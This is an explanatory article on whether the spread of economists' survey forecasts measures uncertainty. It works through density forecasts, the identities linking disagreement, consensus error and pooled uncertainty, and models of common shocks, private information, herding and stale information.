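# Forecaster disagreement as a measure of uncertainty in economic survey forecasts

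## What forecast surveys measure

Forecaster disagreement is the spread among different forecasters' predictions of the same quantity at the same date. Regular surveys have collected such predictions from panels of economists since the 1940s, mostly for inflation, output growth, unemployment and interest rates. Economists often treat the spread as a measure of uncertainty, taking a wider spread as a sign that the future is harder to predict. They use uncertainty to explain investment, bond prices and the costs of inflation, and disagreement is often the only measure of it available.

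Suppose thirty forecasters give point forecasts for next year's inflation that all fall between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. They agree, but none of them need be confident, since each may think inflation could easily turn out to be 0 or 5 percent and regard 2 as the best single guess. Even if all thirty are confident, inflation may not be predictable, because they can all be wrong together. Distinguishing these situations requires knowing how accurate the forecasters expected to be and, later, how far off they were. Some surveys collect forecasters' beliefs about their own accuracy, but most do not.

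### The four surveys

The oldest of these surveys is the Livingston Survey. The newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston started it in 1946, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (the Philadelphia Fed) took it over in 1990, according to the bank's *Livingston Survey* page. Economists from industry, government, banking and academia answer it every June and December. The June 2026 round had 17 participants. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Steady Real GDP Growth and Steady Unemployment Rate* (2026) reports their median forecasts for half-year periods to mid-2027, along with forecasts of interest rates and share prices to the end of 2027 and of average growth and inflation over ten years. Every answer is a point forecast, meaning a single predicted number.

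The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) in late 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed has run it since 1990 with a panel averaging about 40 (Clements, Rich and Tracy, *Surveys of Professionals*, 2022). The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32 respondents, who work at banks, consultancies, universities and a few companies such as Visa. Several of them, including Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics and Sean Snaith of the University of Central Florida, also appear on the Livingston list, so the two panels are not independent samples of opinion.

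The Philadelphia Fed sends the SPF questionnaire just after the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and it prints the recent official figures on the form, so panelists start from much the same public data. They give point forecasts for the current quarter, the next four quarters, the current year and the following year, with further years for some variables. They also give density forecasts, which are probabilities that the outcome will fall in each of several ranges. The survey has included density questions on inflation and output since 1968. The Philadelphia Fed added core inflation (which leaves out food and energy prices) in 2007 and unemployment in 2009.

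Some panelists skip questions. Of the 33 who took part in the second quarter of 2026, 32 forecast unemployment, 30 the GDP price index and only 18 corporate profits, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026* (2026). With panels this small, the spread of forecasts can change from one quarter to the next because different people answered, even if nobody revised their forecast.

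The European Central Bank (ECB) launched its quarterly survey, the ECB SPF, in January 1999. It surveys financial and non-financial institutions, most of them in the euro area, and has averaged a little under 60 respondents, though participation has declined somewhat. The core questions cover inflation, real GDP growth and unemployment. The horizons are the current calendar year and the next two, one and two years ahead, and a longer term of four to five years. For each horizon, respondents give both a point forecast and a density forecast for the same target, which makes the ECB data unusually good for comparing the two.

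The Bank of England's Survey of External Forecasters dates from 1996. Its panel consists of about two dozen City of London firms, consultancies and academic institutes. Each quarter the Bank asks them for central forecasts of inflation and growth, and for the probabilities that each will fall within given ranges, at horizons of up to three years.

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the end of the period it concerns. Changing horizons cause some trouble in the US survey, where most of the density questions concern calendar years. Clements and colleagues give the example of inflation in 2016, for which panelists made eight density forecasts, the first in early 2015 with nearly two years to go and the last in late 2016 with less than a quarter left. Forecasters know far more by the eighth forecast than they did at the first, so both their uncertainty and their disagreement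 tend to shrink over the year and jump when the target changes to the next year. D'Amico and Orphanides (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Forecasting*, build an approximate year-ahead series from the current-year answers of the first two quarters and the next-year answers of the last two. The horizon still varies over the year, at 4, 3, 6 and 5 quarters, and some of the seasonal pattern remains.

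### From probability ranges to a standard deviation

A density question lists ranges of possible outcomes, and the respondent assigns a probability to each so that the probabilities add up to 100. For example, a question about next year's inflation might use ranges half a percentage point wide, the width the US SPF adopted for GDP price inflation in 2014. Analysts treat a range printed as "1.5 to 1.9" as running from 1.5 up to 2.0, with a midpoint of 1.75.

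| Range (percent) | Probability | Midpoint | Probability × midpoint | Probability × squared distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 0.20 | 1.75 | 0.350 | 0.072 |
| 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 0.005 |
| 2.5 to 2.9 | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0.550 | 0.032 |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 0.325 | 0.081 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 2.350 | 0.190 |

The mean of this forecaster's distribution is 2.35 percent. The variance is 0.19, so the standard deviation is about 0.44 percentage points. This standard deviation is the forecaster's individual uncertainty, meaning the spread of their density forecast.

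The calculation places all the probability in a range at its midpoint, although outcomes can fall anywhere in the range. Grouping outcomes into ranges tends to inflate the variance, so D'Amico and Orphanides subtract one twelfth of the squared width of a range (Sheppard's correction). Here the correction lowers the standard deviation to 0.41. Spreading the probability evenly across each range and then applying the same correction gives 0.44 again, so the choice makes little difference in this case.

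It matters more when the ranges are wide or the forecaster uses few of them. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* lists every set of ranges since 1968, and they have changed a good deal. From 1985 to 1991 the ranges for inflation were two points wide, with everything under 2 percent in the bottom one. Our forecaster, with the same beliefs, would have put 20 percent there and 80 percent in "2 to 3.9". If the bottom range is closed off at zero, the midpoint method gives a standard deviation of 0.8 before correction. From mid-1981 to early 1985 the lowest range was everything below 4 percent, so our forecaster would have put 100 percent there and the computed uncertainty would have been zero.

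Respondents add further imprecision by rounding. D'Amico and Orphanides examined the US answers since 1992 and found that at a horizon of one quarter almost 60 percent of respondents put all their probability into one or two ranges, while at eight quarters about 60 percent used four or more. Nearly 80 percent of the two-range answers were in multiples of ten. Someone who writes 50 and 50 may have rounded away a 4 percent chance of landing on either side of the two ranges, or may see no such chance, and the answer looks the same in both cases. D'Amico and Orphanides conclude that accurate measures of uncertainty may be exceedingly difficult to obtain from this survey one or two quarters ahead, and that the problem is less serious at longer horizons.

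### Disagreement, consensus and error

Disagreement is the spread of point forecasts across a panel of forecasters at one date, for one target. Researchers measure it by the variance, the standard deviation or the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The Philadelphia Fed publishes the interquartile range. These measures can respond differently to an outlier. Five forecasts of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 percent have a standard deviation of 0.14 and an interquartile range of 0.2. If the last forecast is 4.2 percent instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.91, while the interquartile range stays at 0.2. Whether one outlying forecast should count as disagreement depends on the purpose, but readers should know which measure was used.

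Where density forecasts exist, some researchers, including D'Amico and Orphanides, compute disagreement from the means of the individual distributions rather than from the point forecasts. They do this partly because it is unclear what a point forecast represents. Clements and colleagues note that it may be the mean, the median or the most likely value of the forecaster's distribution, and the surveys do not specify which to report. In the invented answer above, the mean is 2.35, the median about 2.30 and the middle of the most likely range 2.25, so three people with identical beliefs could report three different numbers and appear to disagree. When the ECB asked its panellists in 2008, 2013 and 2018 what their point forecasts represented, most respondents at first said the mean, but the other two answers have become more common. There is no comparable information for the US panel.

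The consensus forecast is the mean or median of the panel's point forecasts. The name is a little misleading, since every panel has a consensus forecast, even when its members disagree widely.

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, whether an individual forecaster's or the consensus. If the consensus was 2.0 percent and inflation came in at 3.5 percent, the consensus error was 1.5 percentage points. Uncertainty judged from past errors is called ex post, to distinguish it from the ex ante uncertainty judged when the forecast is made, as in density forecasts. The errors themselves can be ambiguous, because statistical offices revise GDP for years and, as Clements and colleagues point out, panelists receive no guidance on which release to predict.

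### Four cases

The economists Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros distinguished disagreement from uncertainty in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, a 1983 working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1987. They use "consensus" for the degree of agreement among point predictions, and "uncertainty" for how diffuse the probability distributions behind those predictions are. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations. The table gives invented inflation forecasts from three people, with the standard deviation each person attaches to their own forecast.

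| Case | Point forecasts (percent) | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Individual uncertainty (each forecaster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close together, narrow | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Close together, wide | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| Far apart, narrow | 0.5, 2.0, 3.5 | 1.22 | 0.3 |
| Far apart, wide | 0.5, 2.0, 3.5 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Forecasters can agree or disagree with one another whether or not they are individually uncertain. In November, forecasts of this year's inflation should be close together, and each forecaster's range of likely outcomes should be narrow, because most of the price data are already in. Forecasts for five years ahead may be close together but have wide ranges, because forecasters with nothing better to go on all use the central bank's target while recognizing that a great deal could happen. Forecasters who follow rival theories would probably give forecasts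 that are far apart but have narrow ranges, because each is sure of their own model. In the first weeks of a pandemic, forecasts may be far apart and have wide ranges.

Someone who sees only the point forecasts cannot tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. In the second row low disagreement hides a great deal of uncertainty, and in the third a panel of people who feel no doubt at all produces a spread that an outside observer would naturally take for doubt. (The observer may have a point, since at most one of the three can be right. But that is the observer's uncertainty, and none of the forecasters shares it.)

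The four cases show that disagreement and uncertainty can differ, but not how often they do. A researcher who wants to know whether uncertainty was higher in 1980 than in 1965 only needs the two to rise and fall together, not to be equal. A table of hypothetical panels cannot show whether they do. Zarnowitz and Lambros examined this question using the density forecasts of the US SPF, and many later studies followed theirs.

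### Why economists used disagreement anyway

The main reason was a lack of data. Economists in the 1970s had no long record of how unsure people had been about inflation. Even in 2008, D'Amico and Orphanides wrote that virtually all surveys of analysts, forecasters, businesses and households collected point predictions, and they treated the SPF as an exception.

Such a record was also in strong demand. Inflation was high, and it was not obvious from theory why steady, fully expected inflation would do much harm. Milton Friedman gave an influential answer in his 1976 Nobel lecture, arguing that high inflation tends to be erratic. People then find it hard to tell whether the price of their own product is rising or all prices are, long contracts become risky, and the economy works less efficiently. Testing this requires measures of both inflation and inflation uncertainty.

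The Livingston survey offered a substitute, with twice-yearly forecasts from a few dozen economists going back to 1946. Researchers took the standard deviation of its inflation forecasts across respondents and called it inflation uncertainty. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* cites two papers from this period: Cukierman and Wachtel (1979), on how differences in inflation expectations relate to the variability of inflation, and Makin (1982), on inflation uncertainty and real economic activity. Researchers probably preferred the thirty years of Livingston data to the SPF's density forecasts, which existed by then but covered barely a decade. The SPF's ranges had also shifted twice as inflation rose, its output question concerned nominal rather than real output, and in some quarters the form asked about the following year instead of the current one.

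Economists had some reason to use disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty. When the economy is hard to read, forecasters can more easily weigh the same evidence differently, so their forecasts should differ more. If each forecaster also becomes less sure of his or her own forecast at such times, disagreement will track uncertainty. Users of the measure knew that it relied on this assumption, since Bomberger and Frazer checked the dispersion of Livingston survey forecasts against the forecasters' past errors as early as 1981. Zarnowitz and Lambros objected that economists had come to treat the assumption as a definition, interpreting dispersion as "uncertainty" without asking whether the forecasters felt uncertain. In 2022, Clements and colleagues described the practice as still common in empirical work where direct measures of uncertainty are missing.

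## The mathematics of disagreement and uncertainty

Algebra shows which part of a forecaster's likely error appears in the spread of a panel's forecasts and which part does not, but it cannot establish whether disagreement and uncertainty rise and fall together. Two identities hold for every panel. Any stronger result requires a model of where errors come from, and that result depends on the model chosen.

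A panel of three forecasters can illustrate both identities. They predict inflation of 1, 2 and 3 percent, and each gives their forecast a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Inflation turns out to be 4 percent. The consensus forecast is 2 percent, and disagreement, measured as the variance of the forecasts, is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67.

### Individual errors and the consensus error

The three forecasters missed by 3, 2 and 1 points. Their squared errors are 9, 4 and 1, which average 4.67. The consensus missed by 2 points, so its squared error is 4. The difference between 4.67 and 4 is 0.67, the same number as the disagreement, and this happens with any set of forecasts and any outcome:

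average squared individual error = squared error of the consensus + disagreement

To see why, write A for the outcome, F for one person's forecast and M for the consensus. The person's error is the consensus error less the person's distance from the consensus, so A − F = (A − M) − (F − M). Squaring both sides gives

(A − F)² = (A − M)² − 2(A − M)(F − M) + (F − M)²

Averaging across the panel leaves the first term on the right unchanged, because it is the same for every forecaster. The middle term vanishes, because A − M is also the same for every forecaster and the distances from a mean average to zero. The last term averages to the disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, note that the identity appears in a 1983 paper by Robert Engle and that Scott Page later named it the "prediction diversity theorem".

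The identity holds for any set of forecasters, even if they are biased, copy one another or guess. It requires that the consensus be a mean, that errors be squared, and that the variance be calculated by dividing by the number of forecasters. It fails for medians and interquartile ranges. It also holds with unequal weights, as long as the same weights apply throughout, and for probabilities of a yes-or-no event if the outcome counts as 1 or 0.

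It follows that the squared error of the consensus can never exceed the panel's average squared error, although it can exceed that of a particular member, and the person who forecast 3 percent did better than the consensus. Disagreement also sets a minimum for the panel's average squared error, but no maximum. With these forecasts, the average would have been 0.67, the minimum, if inflation had been 2 percent, and 64.67 if it had been 10 percent. For a panel in perfect agreement, the minimum is zero. Anyone who uses disagreement to measure uncertainty therefore observes only one of the two terms in the average squared error and must guess the other, the squared error of the consensus, which is unknown until the outcome arrives.

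Averaged over many dates, the identity gives a measure of how uncertain forecasts have been in the past. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, argue that a policymaker with a panel of experts faces the uncertainty of a typical member drawn at random. On that view, the right measure is the left-hand side of the identity, and the usual practice of looking only at the past errors of the consensus omits disagreement.

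They also show that the order of averaging matters. The Federal Reserve's policy committee publishes benchmark figures for past uncertainty based on a method by Reifschneider and Tulip, which computes each forecaster's root mean squared error and then averages the results. If two forecasters have root mean squared errors of 1 and 3 points, this method gives 2, whereas averaging the squared errors and then taking the root gives 2.24. The two methods agree only when all forecasters are equally accurate. Because the identity concerns squares, it does not hold when standard deviations are averaged instead.

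### Pooling the density forecasts

The first identity needs the outcome, so it is of limited use on the day of the forecast. Density forecasts allow a similar calculation in advance. The Philadelphia Fed and the ECB both combine their panelists' densities by averaging them: if three forecasters give a range 20, 30 and 70 percent, the combined distribution gives it 40. The variance of the combined distribution is the pooled uncertainty, and Kenneth Wallis drew attention in 2005 to a simple formula for it:

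pooled uncertainty = average individual uncertainty + disagreement

Drawing an outcome from the combined distribution amounts to picking a forecaster at random and then drawing from that person's density. The density of the forecaster who expects 3 percent has a variance of 1 around its own mean. Its average squared deviation from the panel's mean of 2 percent is 2, because the squared distance between the two means adds 1. The forecaster who expects 1 percent also contributes 2, and the one who expects 2 percent contributes 1. The variance of the combined distribution is the average of these three contributions, 5/3 or about 1.67, which equals the average individual variance of 1 plus disagreement of about 0.67.

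This too is arithmetic, so it holds whether or not the densities are sensible, and it does not depend on the outcome of 4 percent. It requires only that disagreement be calculated from the means of the densities, which may differ from the point forecasts that panelists report.

Because disagreement is a component of pooled uncertainty, the two tend to move together even if individual forecasters never become less sure of themselves. In the invented panels from the previous section, disagreement makes up 1.50 of the pooled variance of 1.59 for the forecasters who were far apart and confident, but less than 0.01 of the 2.26 for those who were close together and unsure. A study that correlates disagreement with pooled uncertainty is therefore partly correlating disagreement with itself. Zarnowitz and Lambros asked about the other component, the average uncertainty of individual forecasters.

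Knüppel and Krüger showed that the pooled variance overstates the expected squared error of the consensus by twice the expected disagreement if forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly on average, so that the variances they state match the squared errors they go on to make. Under that assumption, the first identity implies that the expected squared error of the consensus is average individual uncertainty minus expected disagreement, while pooled uncertainty is average individual uncertainty plus disagreement. If individual uncertainty averages 1 and disagreement averages 0.67, the consensus has an expected squared error of 0.33 and the pooled variance is 1.67, five times as large.

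The condition about accuracy matters. In the three-person example, the forecasters stated variances of 1, but their squared errors averaged 4.67. One year is little evidence, but if errors this large continued, the forecasters' densities would be too narrow, and the extra width from pooling would help correct them. Knüppel and Krüger make the same point and recommend dropping the disagreement term where individual variances are about right, which they expect mainly when the forecasts come from statistical models.

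That leaves average individual uncertainty as the measure. Lahiri and colleagues obtain its ex post counterpart by adding disagreement to the errors of the consensus. The two papers therefore use related measures, although one removes disagreement and the other adds it.

### Common shocks and idiosyncratic errors

Neither identity explains why disagreement should change when uncertainty does. In 2010 Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng approached this with a model that divides each forecaster's error into two parts:

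individual error = common shock + idiosyncratic error

A common shock is an unforeseen event that moves every forecaster's error in the same direction, such as a jump in oil prices in June after everyone has forecast the year's inflation in January. The idiosyncratic error is the part of a forecaster's error that the others do not share. One forecaster may have misjudged wages, and another may have put too much weight on import prices. The model assumes that both parts average zero, that the common shock is unrelated to the idiosyncratic errors, and that the idiosyncratic errors are unrelated to one another.

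Because the parts are unrelated, their variances add. A forecaster's uncertainty is the variance of common shocks plus the variance of that person's idiosyncratic error. The common shock has not yet happened when the panel fills in the questionnaire, so it cannot push the forecasts apart. Only idiosyncratic errors do that, and in a large panel disagreement equals their average variance. (In a panel of n it is smaller by the fraction 1/n, because the consensus absorbs a little of each person's error. With 30 forecasters that is about 3 percent.) It follows that

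average individual uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks

This claim is about the errors forecasters can expect. Applying it to density forecasts requires the same assumption as before, that their stated variances match those errors.

The equation implies that disagreement is a poorer measure of uncertainty when the common shock has a larger variance. In the version of the model that Lahiri and colleagues use, this shock is the accumulated effect of everything unforeseen between the forecast and the end of the target year, so the gap between uncertainty and disagreement should widen at longer horizons. For example, if each quarter brings a common shock with a variance of 0.1, and idiosyncratic errors have a variance of 0.2 at every horizon, uncertainty rises from 0.3 one quarter ahead to 1.0 eight quarters ahead, and the share that disagreement accounts for falls from two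 thirds to one fifth.

The gap should also widen in turbulent times. If the variance of the quarterly shocks rises from 0.1 to 0.4, uncertainty eight quarters ahead rises from 1.0 to 3.4, while disagreement stays at 0.2. Researchers can check both predictions against the density forecasts in the US SPF.

Disagreement can be lower than uncertainty and still be a useful proxy for it if the variance of common shocks at a given horizon is constant. The two would then rise and fall together, so economists could use disagreement to compare uncertainty in 1980 with uncertainty in 1965. Disagreement becomes less reliable when the variance of common shocks changes, and that variance probably changes most in the episodes for which economists most want a measure of uncertainty.

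Disagreement in any one quarter also depends on chance. Knüppel and Krüger give an example with two forecasters. In a simple version of it, the outcome is the sum of three independent quantities, each with a variance of 1. The first forecaster observes only the first quantity, the second observes only the second, and nobody observes the third. Each forecasts what he or she can see and correctly states a variance of 2. The forecasts are close when the two observed quantities happen to be similar and far apart when they are not. Uncertainty is still 2 in every period, so the changes in disagreement are noise. If the quantities are normally distributed, disagreement is also statistically independent of the squared error of the consensus.

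Knüppel and Krüger prove a more general version. Disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the consensus if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased, and the weights in the consensus minimize its expected squared error. They call these conditions strict. Joint normality is especially demanding because it implies that uncertainty never changes over time, and disagreement is supposed to detect such changes. The result is a reason to suspect that some of the movement in disagreement is chance, but it doesn't prove that all of it is. Even if the other conditions hold, disagreement can be correlated with the squared error when the weights are badly chosen. For example, if an accurate and a very inaccurate forecaster count equally, a wide spread often means that the inaccurate one has pulled the consensus away from the outcome.

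### Inside individual uncertainty, or on top of it

Lahiri and Sheng's model and Wallis's formula are consistent because they break down different quantities. In the model, disagreement is one component of individual uncertainty. In the formula, disagreement is added to average individual uncertainty to give the variance of the combined forecast distribution.

Forecasters who are realistic about their accuracy allow for both events that nobody foresaw and their own misjudgments. Both make their densities wider. The misjudgments also make the panel's forecasts differ, so the variance of each density already includes an amount equal to the disagreement. Averaging the densities adds that amount a second time because their centers differ. The table shows a large panel with a common-shock variance of 0.33 and an idiosyncratic variance of 0.67.

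| Quantity | Made up of | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error of the consensus | Common shocks | 0.33 |
| Average individual uncertainty | Common shocks + disagreement | 1.00 |
| Pooled uncertainty | Common shocks + twice the disagreement | 1.67 |

If each forecaster is convinced that his or her own model is right and allows only for unforeseen events, the stated variances are 0.33 each, and pooling raises the total to 1.00, the true uncertainty of a typical member. Wallis's formula thus adds the variance from misjudgment that these forecasters overlooked, but it would count that variance twice for forecasters who had already allowed for it. Evidence on whether density forecasts are wide enough is needed to tell which case describes a real panel.

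Lahiri and Sheng's framework also allows for lasting differences in outlook. A forecaster who is always half a point too high adds to disagreement every quarter, even if the future has become no harder to predict. When Lahiri and colleagues measured this component in forecasts of US output growth and inflation, it was very small compared with the common and idiosyncratic variances. A bias that the whole panel shares would not affect disagreement.

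### Public and private information

Lahiri and Sheng take the two variances as given, although forecasters have some control over them. A forecaster with poor private information can ignore it and stay close to the published data. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, raise this point about an earlier model of company analysts, in which the common and idiosyncratic errors were also separate inputs. In their own model, analysts decide how much to rely on each kind of information, which links the two errors.

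The setup uses precision, which is one divided by the variance. All forecasters share some public information about the outcome, such as official statistics, with precision p. Each also receives a private signal, equal to the true outcome plus noise that nobody else shares, with precision s. The signal might be a bank's payments data or a consultancy's conversations with retailers. The best forecast weights each source by its precision:

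forecast = (p × public value + s × private signal) / (p + s)

If public information suggests 2 percent, the private signal suggests 4 percent, and they are equally precise, the forecast is 3 percent.

Precisions of independent information add up, so each forecaster's uncertainty is 1/(p + s). The forecasts differ only because of the noise in the signals. That noise has variance 1/s, and each forecast takes on a fraction s/(p + s) of the noise. Disagreement, the variance across forecasters, is therefore the square of that fraction times 1/s, which simplifies to s/(p + s)². The rest of each forecaster's uncertainty, p/(p + s)², comes from errors in the public information, which everyone shares. Uncertainty is still disagreement plus a common component, as in Lahiri and Sheng's equation, but both terms now depend on p and s.

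| Public precision p | Private precision s | Uncertainty 1/(p + s) | Disagreement s/(p + s)² | Weight on private signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 50% |

When public information becomes less precise, from the first row to the second, forecasters rely more on their own signals. Those signals differ, so the forecasts spread out, and disagreement rises along with uncertainty. When private signals become less precise instead, as in the third row, uncertainty rises by the same amount, but disagreement falls by two thirds because forecasters give their signals so little weight that all the forecasts are close to the public value. The forecaster with a public value of 2 percent and a private signal of 4 percent would forecast 3.8 percent in the second row and 2.2 percent in the third.

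The second and third rows have the same uncertainty, but disagreement is ten times as large in the second. Someone who knew only the disagreement would rank the third row as the least uncertain of the four.

Disagreement divided by uncertainty is s/(p + s), the share of a forecaster's total precision that comes from private information. Disagreement is a reliable guide to uncertainty when that share is steady. In the last row, both kinds of information are one-tenth as precise as in the first, so the share is unchanged and both measures are ten times as large.

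Kozeniauskas, Orlik and Veldkamp (2017) apply the same reasoning to a model of the wider economy in *What Are Uncertainty Shocks?*. Past GDP is public information, and it predicts future GDP less accurately when the economy becomes more volatile, which corresponds to a fall in p. They conclude that changes in volatility can explain why disagreement and other measures of uncertainty often rise together, whereas changes in the noise of signals can move them in opposite directions.

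The effect of private noise on disagreement also depends on the starting point. For a given p, disagreement is greatest when s equals p. With p = 1, it is 0.16 at s = 4, 0.25 at s = 1 and 0.08 at s = 0.1. As private signals steadily worsen (as s falls), disagreement therefore rises and then falls, while uncertainty rises throughout.

In the table, raising s from 0.1 to 1 triples disagreement while cutting uncertainty from 0.91 to 0.50, so an investor who took the wider spread as a sign of greater risk would be wrong. *Information and Diversity of Analyst Opinion* (Barry and Jennings, 1992) demonstrated the same effect for company analysts, whose opinions can become more diverse even though they have more private information.

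Barry and Jennings add that diversity of opinion may overstate the risk if the market combines what individual investors know. With 30 analysts and p = s = 1, disagreement is 0.25, but if someone could gather all 30 signals, the precisions would sum to 31 and uncertainty would be only 0.03. Averaging the 30 forecasts still leaves an expected squared error of 0.26, because every forecast gives half its weight to the same public information, whose error does not average out.

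Not every model with private signals gives these signs. In *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty*, Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues (2023) build one in which larger shocks to the economy raise uncertainty and lower disagreement, while noisier private signals raise both. This may be partly due to how they define disagreement. Their index, based on a survey of US consumers, reflects how evenly respondents divide between expecting conditions to improve and expecting them to worsen. A large shock that moves everyone's expectations in the same direction lowers the index even if people differ widely about the shock's size. The sign of the relation between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the details of the model and the measure, so researchers cannot take it from theory alone.

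### Recovering uncertainty from dispersion and errors

For company earnings there are plenty of point forecasts and published results, but density forecasts are rare. Barron and colleagues therefore turn their formulas round, to infer what analysts knew from the forecasts and the errors. Let D be the average dispersion of the forecasts, this time dividing by one less than the number of analysts N, and let SE be the average squared error of the mean forecast. Then

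uncertainty = (1 − 1/N) × D + SE

For the panel of three, D is 1 and SE is 4, so the estimate of the analysts' uncertainty is 0.67 + 4 = 4.67. This is the same calculation as in the first identity.

The model also divides total uncertainty into common and private components. Errors in the mean forecast come mostly from shared information. Private noise contributes a small amount, D/N, to SE, so the common component is SE − D/N. When all analysts have equally good signals, the private precision s is D divided by the square of total uncertainty, and the public precision p is the common component divided by the same square.

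Barron and colleagues cite a 1998 working paper by Byard that applied the method to annual earnings. Byard found that private information supplied 20 percent of the analysts' total precision a year before the announcement and 56 percent just before it. In this model the private share equals the ratio of disagreement to uncertainty, so disagreement captured about a fifth of uncertainty at the long horizon and more than half at the short one. One would expect this pattern from Lahiri and Sheng's argument, though earnings forecasts are quite different from the forecasts they considered.

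The method has two weaknesses. D and SE are long-run averages, so researchers have to pool many forecasts to estimate them. Analysts have also often been too optimistic, perhaps to please the companies they cover, and this bias inflates SE and therefore the estimate of uncertainty.

### Shared mistakes and herding

All these models treat idiosyncratic errors as independent, but real forecasters read the same research, hire from the same universities and often run similar models, so their errors may be correlated. Suppose each forecaster's error, excluding common shocks, has variance 0.67 and a correlation of 0.5 with every other forecaster's. Each forecaster is as inaccurate as with independent errors, but disagreement in a large panel is only 0.33, half as large, because the shared half of the error variance does not add to the spread between forecasts.

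Counting the shared mistakes as part of the common shock would make Lahiri and Sheng's equation hold again, but it would weaken the equation's predictions. Unforeseen events matter less as the horizon shortens or the economy calms down, whereas a mistake that all forecasters make about how inflation works can persist at short horizons and in quiet years. Disagreement could therefore be misleading even under the conditions where the model implies it is reliable.

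Errors can also cluster. Suppose 30 forecasters are split equally between two schools of thought, with identical errors within each school and unrelated errors between the schools. The panel then contains only two distinct opinions. If the idiosyncratic variance is 0.67, averaging reduces it to 0.33 in the consensus, compared with 0.02 for 30 independent forecasters. Barron and colleagues rule out clusters by assuming that any information two analysts share is common to all, which they describe as their only strong assumption about the information itself.

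Herding also weakens the link between disagreement and uncertainty. Suppose forecasters form their views independently but, not wanting to stand out, publish a number halfway between their own view and the consensus. Forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 percent become 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Every distance from the consensus halves, so disagreement, measured by the variance, falls by three-quarters, from 0.67 to 0.17, although the forecasters have learned nothing and are no more certain. If they instead want to attract attention and publish forecasts 1.5 times as far from the consensus as their own views, at 0.5, 2 and 3.5 percent, disagreement rises to 1.50, again without any change in their beliefs. Researchers have found signs of both behaviors in real panels.

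Herding is hard to tell from learning because the two look the same in published forecasts. A forecaster who moves toward the others because their forecasts contain information has good reason to be more confident, so disagreement and uncertainty both fall. Barron and colleagues leave open how herding affects their measures.

### Old information

Forecasters can also agree because all their information is out of date. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) analyze this case in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*. Their forecasters are identical and rational, use the same correct model, and observe the state of the economy without error whenever they look. They differ only in when they look, so at any moment some have older information than others.

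The quantity they forecast tends to return to a long-run mean. In each period a fraction ρ of its distance from the mean carries over, and a new random shock arrives. A forecaster whose last observation is a periods old predicts the long-run mean plus ρᵃ times the distance last observed. With ρ between 0 and 1, that second term shrinks as the observation ages, and the forecast slides back toward the mean. The forecaster's uncertainty is

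S²(1 − ρ²ᵃ)

where S² is the variance of the quantity over the long run. It is zero for a fresh observation and climbs toward S².

Compare two forecasters, one with information m periods old and the other with information g periods older still. The expected squared difference between their forecasts (four times the variance across the pair) is

S²ρ²ᵐ(1 − ρ²ᵍ)

This shrinks toward zero as m grows, while both forecasters' uncertainty approaches its maximum. The table uses S² = 1, ρ = 0.85 and a gap of g = 2 periods.

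| Age of the fresher information | Uncertainty, fresher | Uncertainty, staler | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 periods | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 periods | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 12 periods | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Disagreement is largest in the first row, where one forecaster knows the truth and the other is moderately informed. It is almost zero in the last row, where neither has useful current information and both forecast the long-run mean. Shrestha and colleagues call this second case stale consensus.

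In each row, the last column is the difference between the two uncertainties. The paper shows that this holds for a much wider class of processes. The expected squared difference between the forecasts equals the extra squared error expected from the forecaster with older information, so it measures how much less accurate that forecaster is than the other, but not how much either of them knows.

The same formulas apply to long horizons, because forecasting h periods ahead has the same effect as using information that is h periods older. If forecasters share a long-run mean, their five-year-ahead forecasts should be close together, even though uncertainty is greatest at that horizon. Lahiri and Sheng's argument requires only that the gap between uncertainty and disagreement widen as the horizon lengthens, but here disagreement shrinks while uncertainty grows.

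This result depends on mean reversion. If the quantity follows a random walk, which has no tendency to return to a mean, an old observation never loses its influence on the forecast. The expected squared difference then depends only on the gap g and stays constant as information ages. Disagreement no longer falls, but it still fails to track uncertainty, which keeps growing.

The paper does not test any of this on survey data. It also assumes, generously, that all forecasters know the long-run mean and how quickly the variable returns to it. Real forecasters may disagree about trend growth or about where inflation will settle, and if they do, their long-range forecasts will still differ however old their information is.

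## Disagreement and self-reported uncertainty in the United States

Panelists in the US SPF state their own uncertainty in density forecasts, so researchers can check whether disagreement rises and falls with it. At least six studies have done this, mostly with inflation forecasts. Although they all used the same survey, some concluded that disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty and others that it is a weak one.

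### Comparing the two measures

Zarnowitz and Lambros made the first comparison, using only panelists who had answered at least 12 surveys. They found that average individual uncertainty was higher when the panel expected higher inflation.

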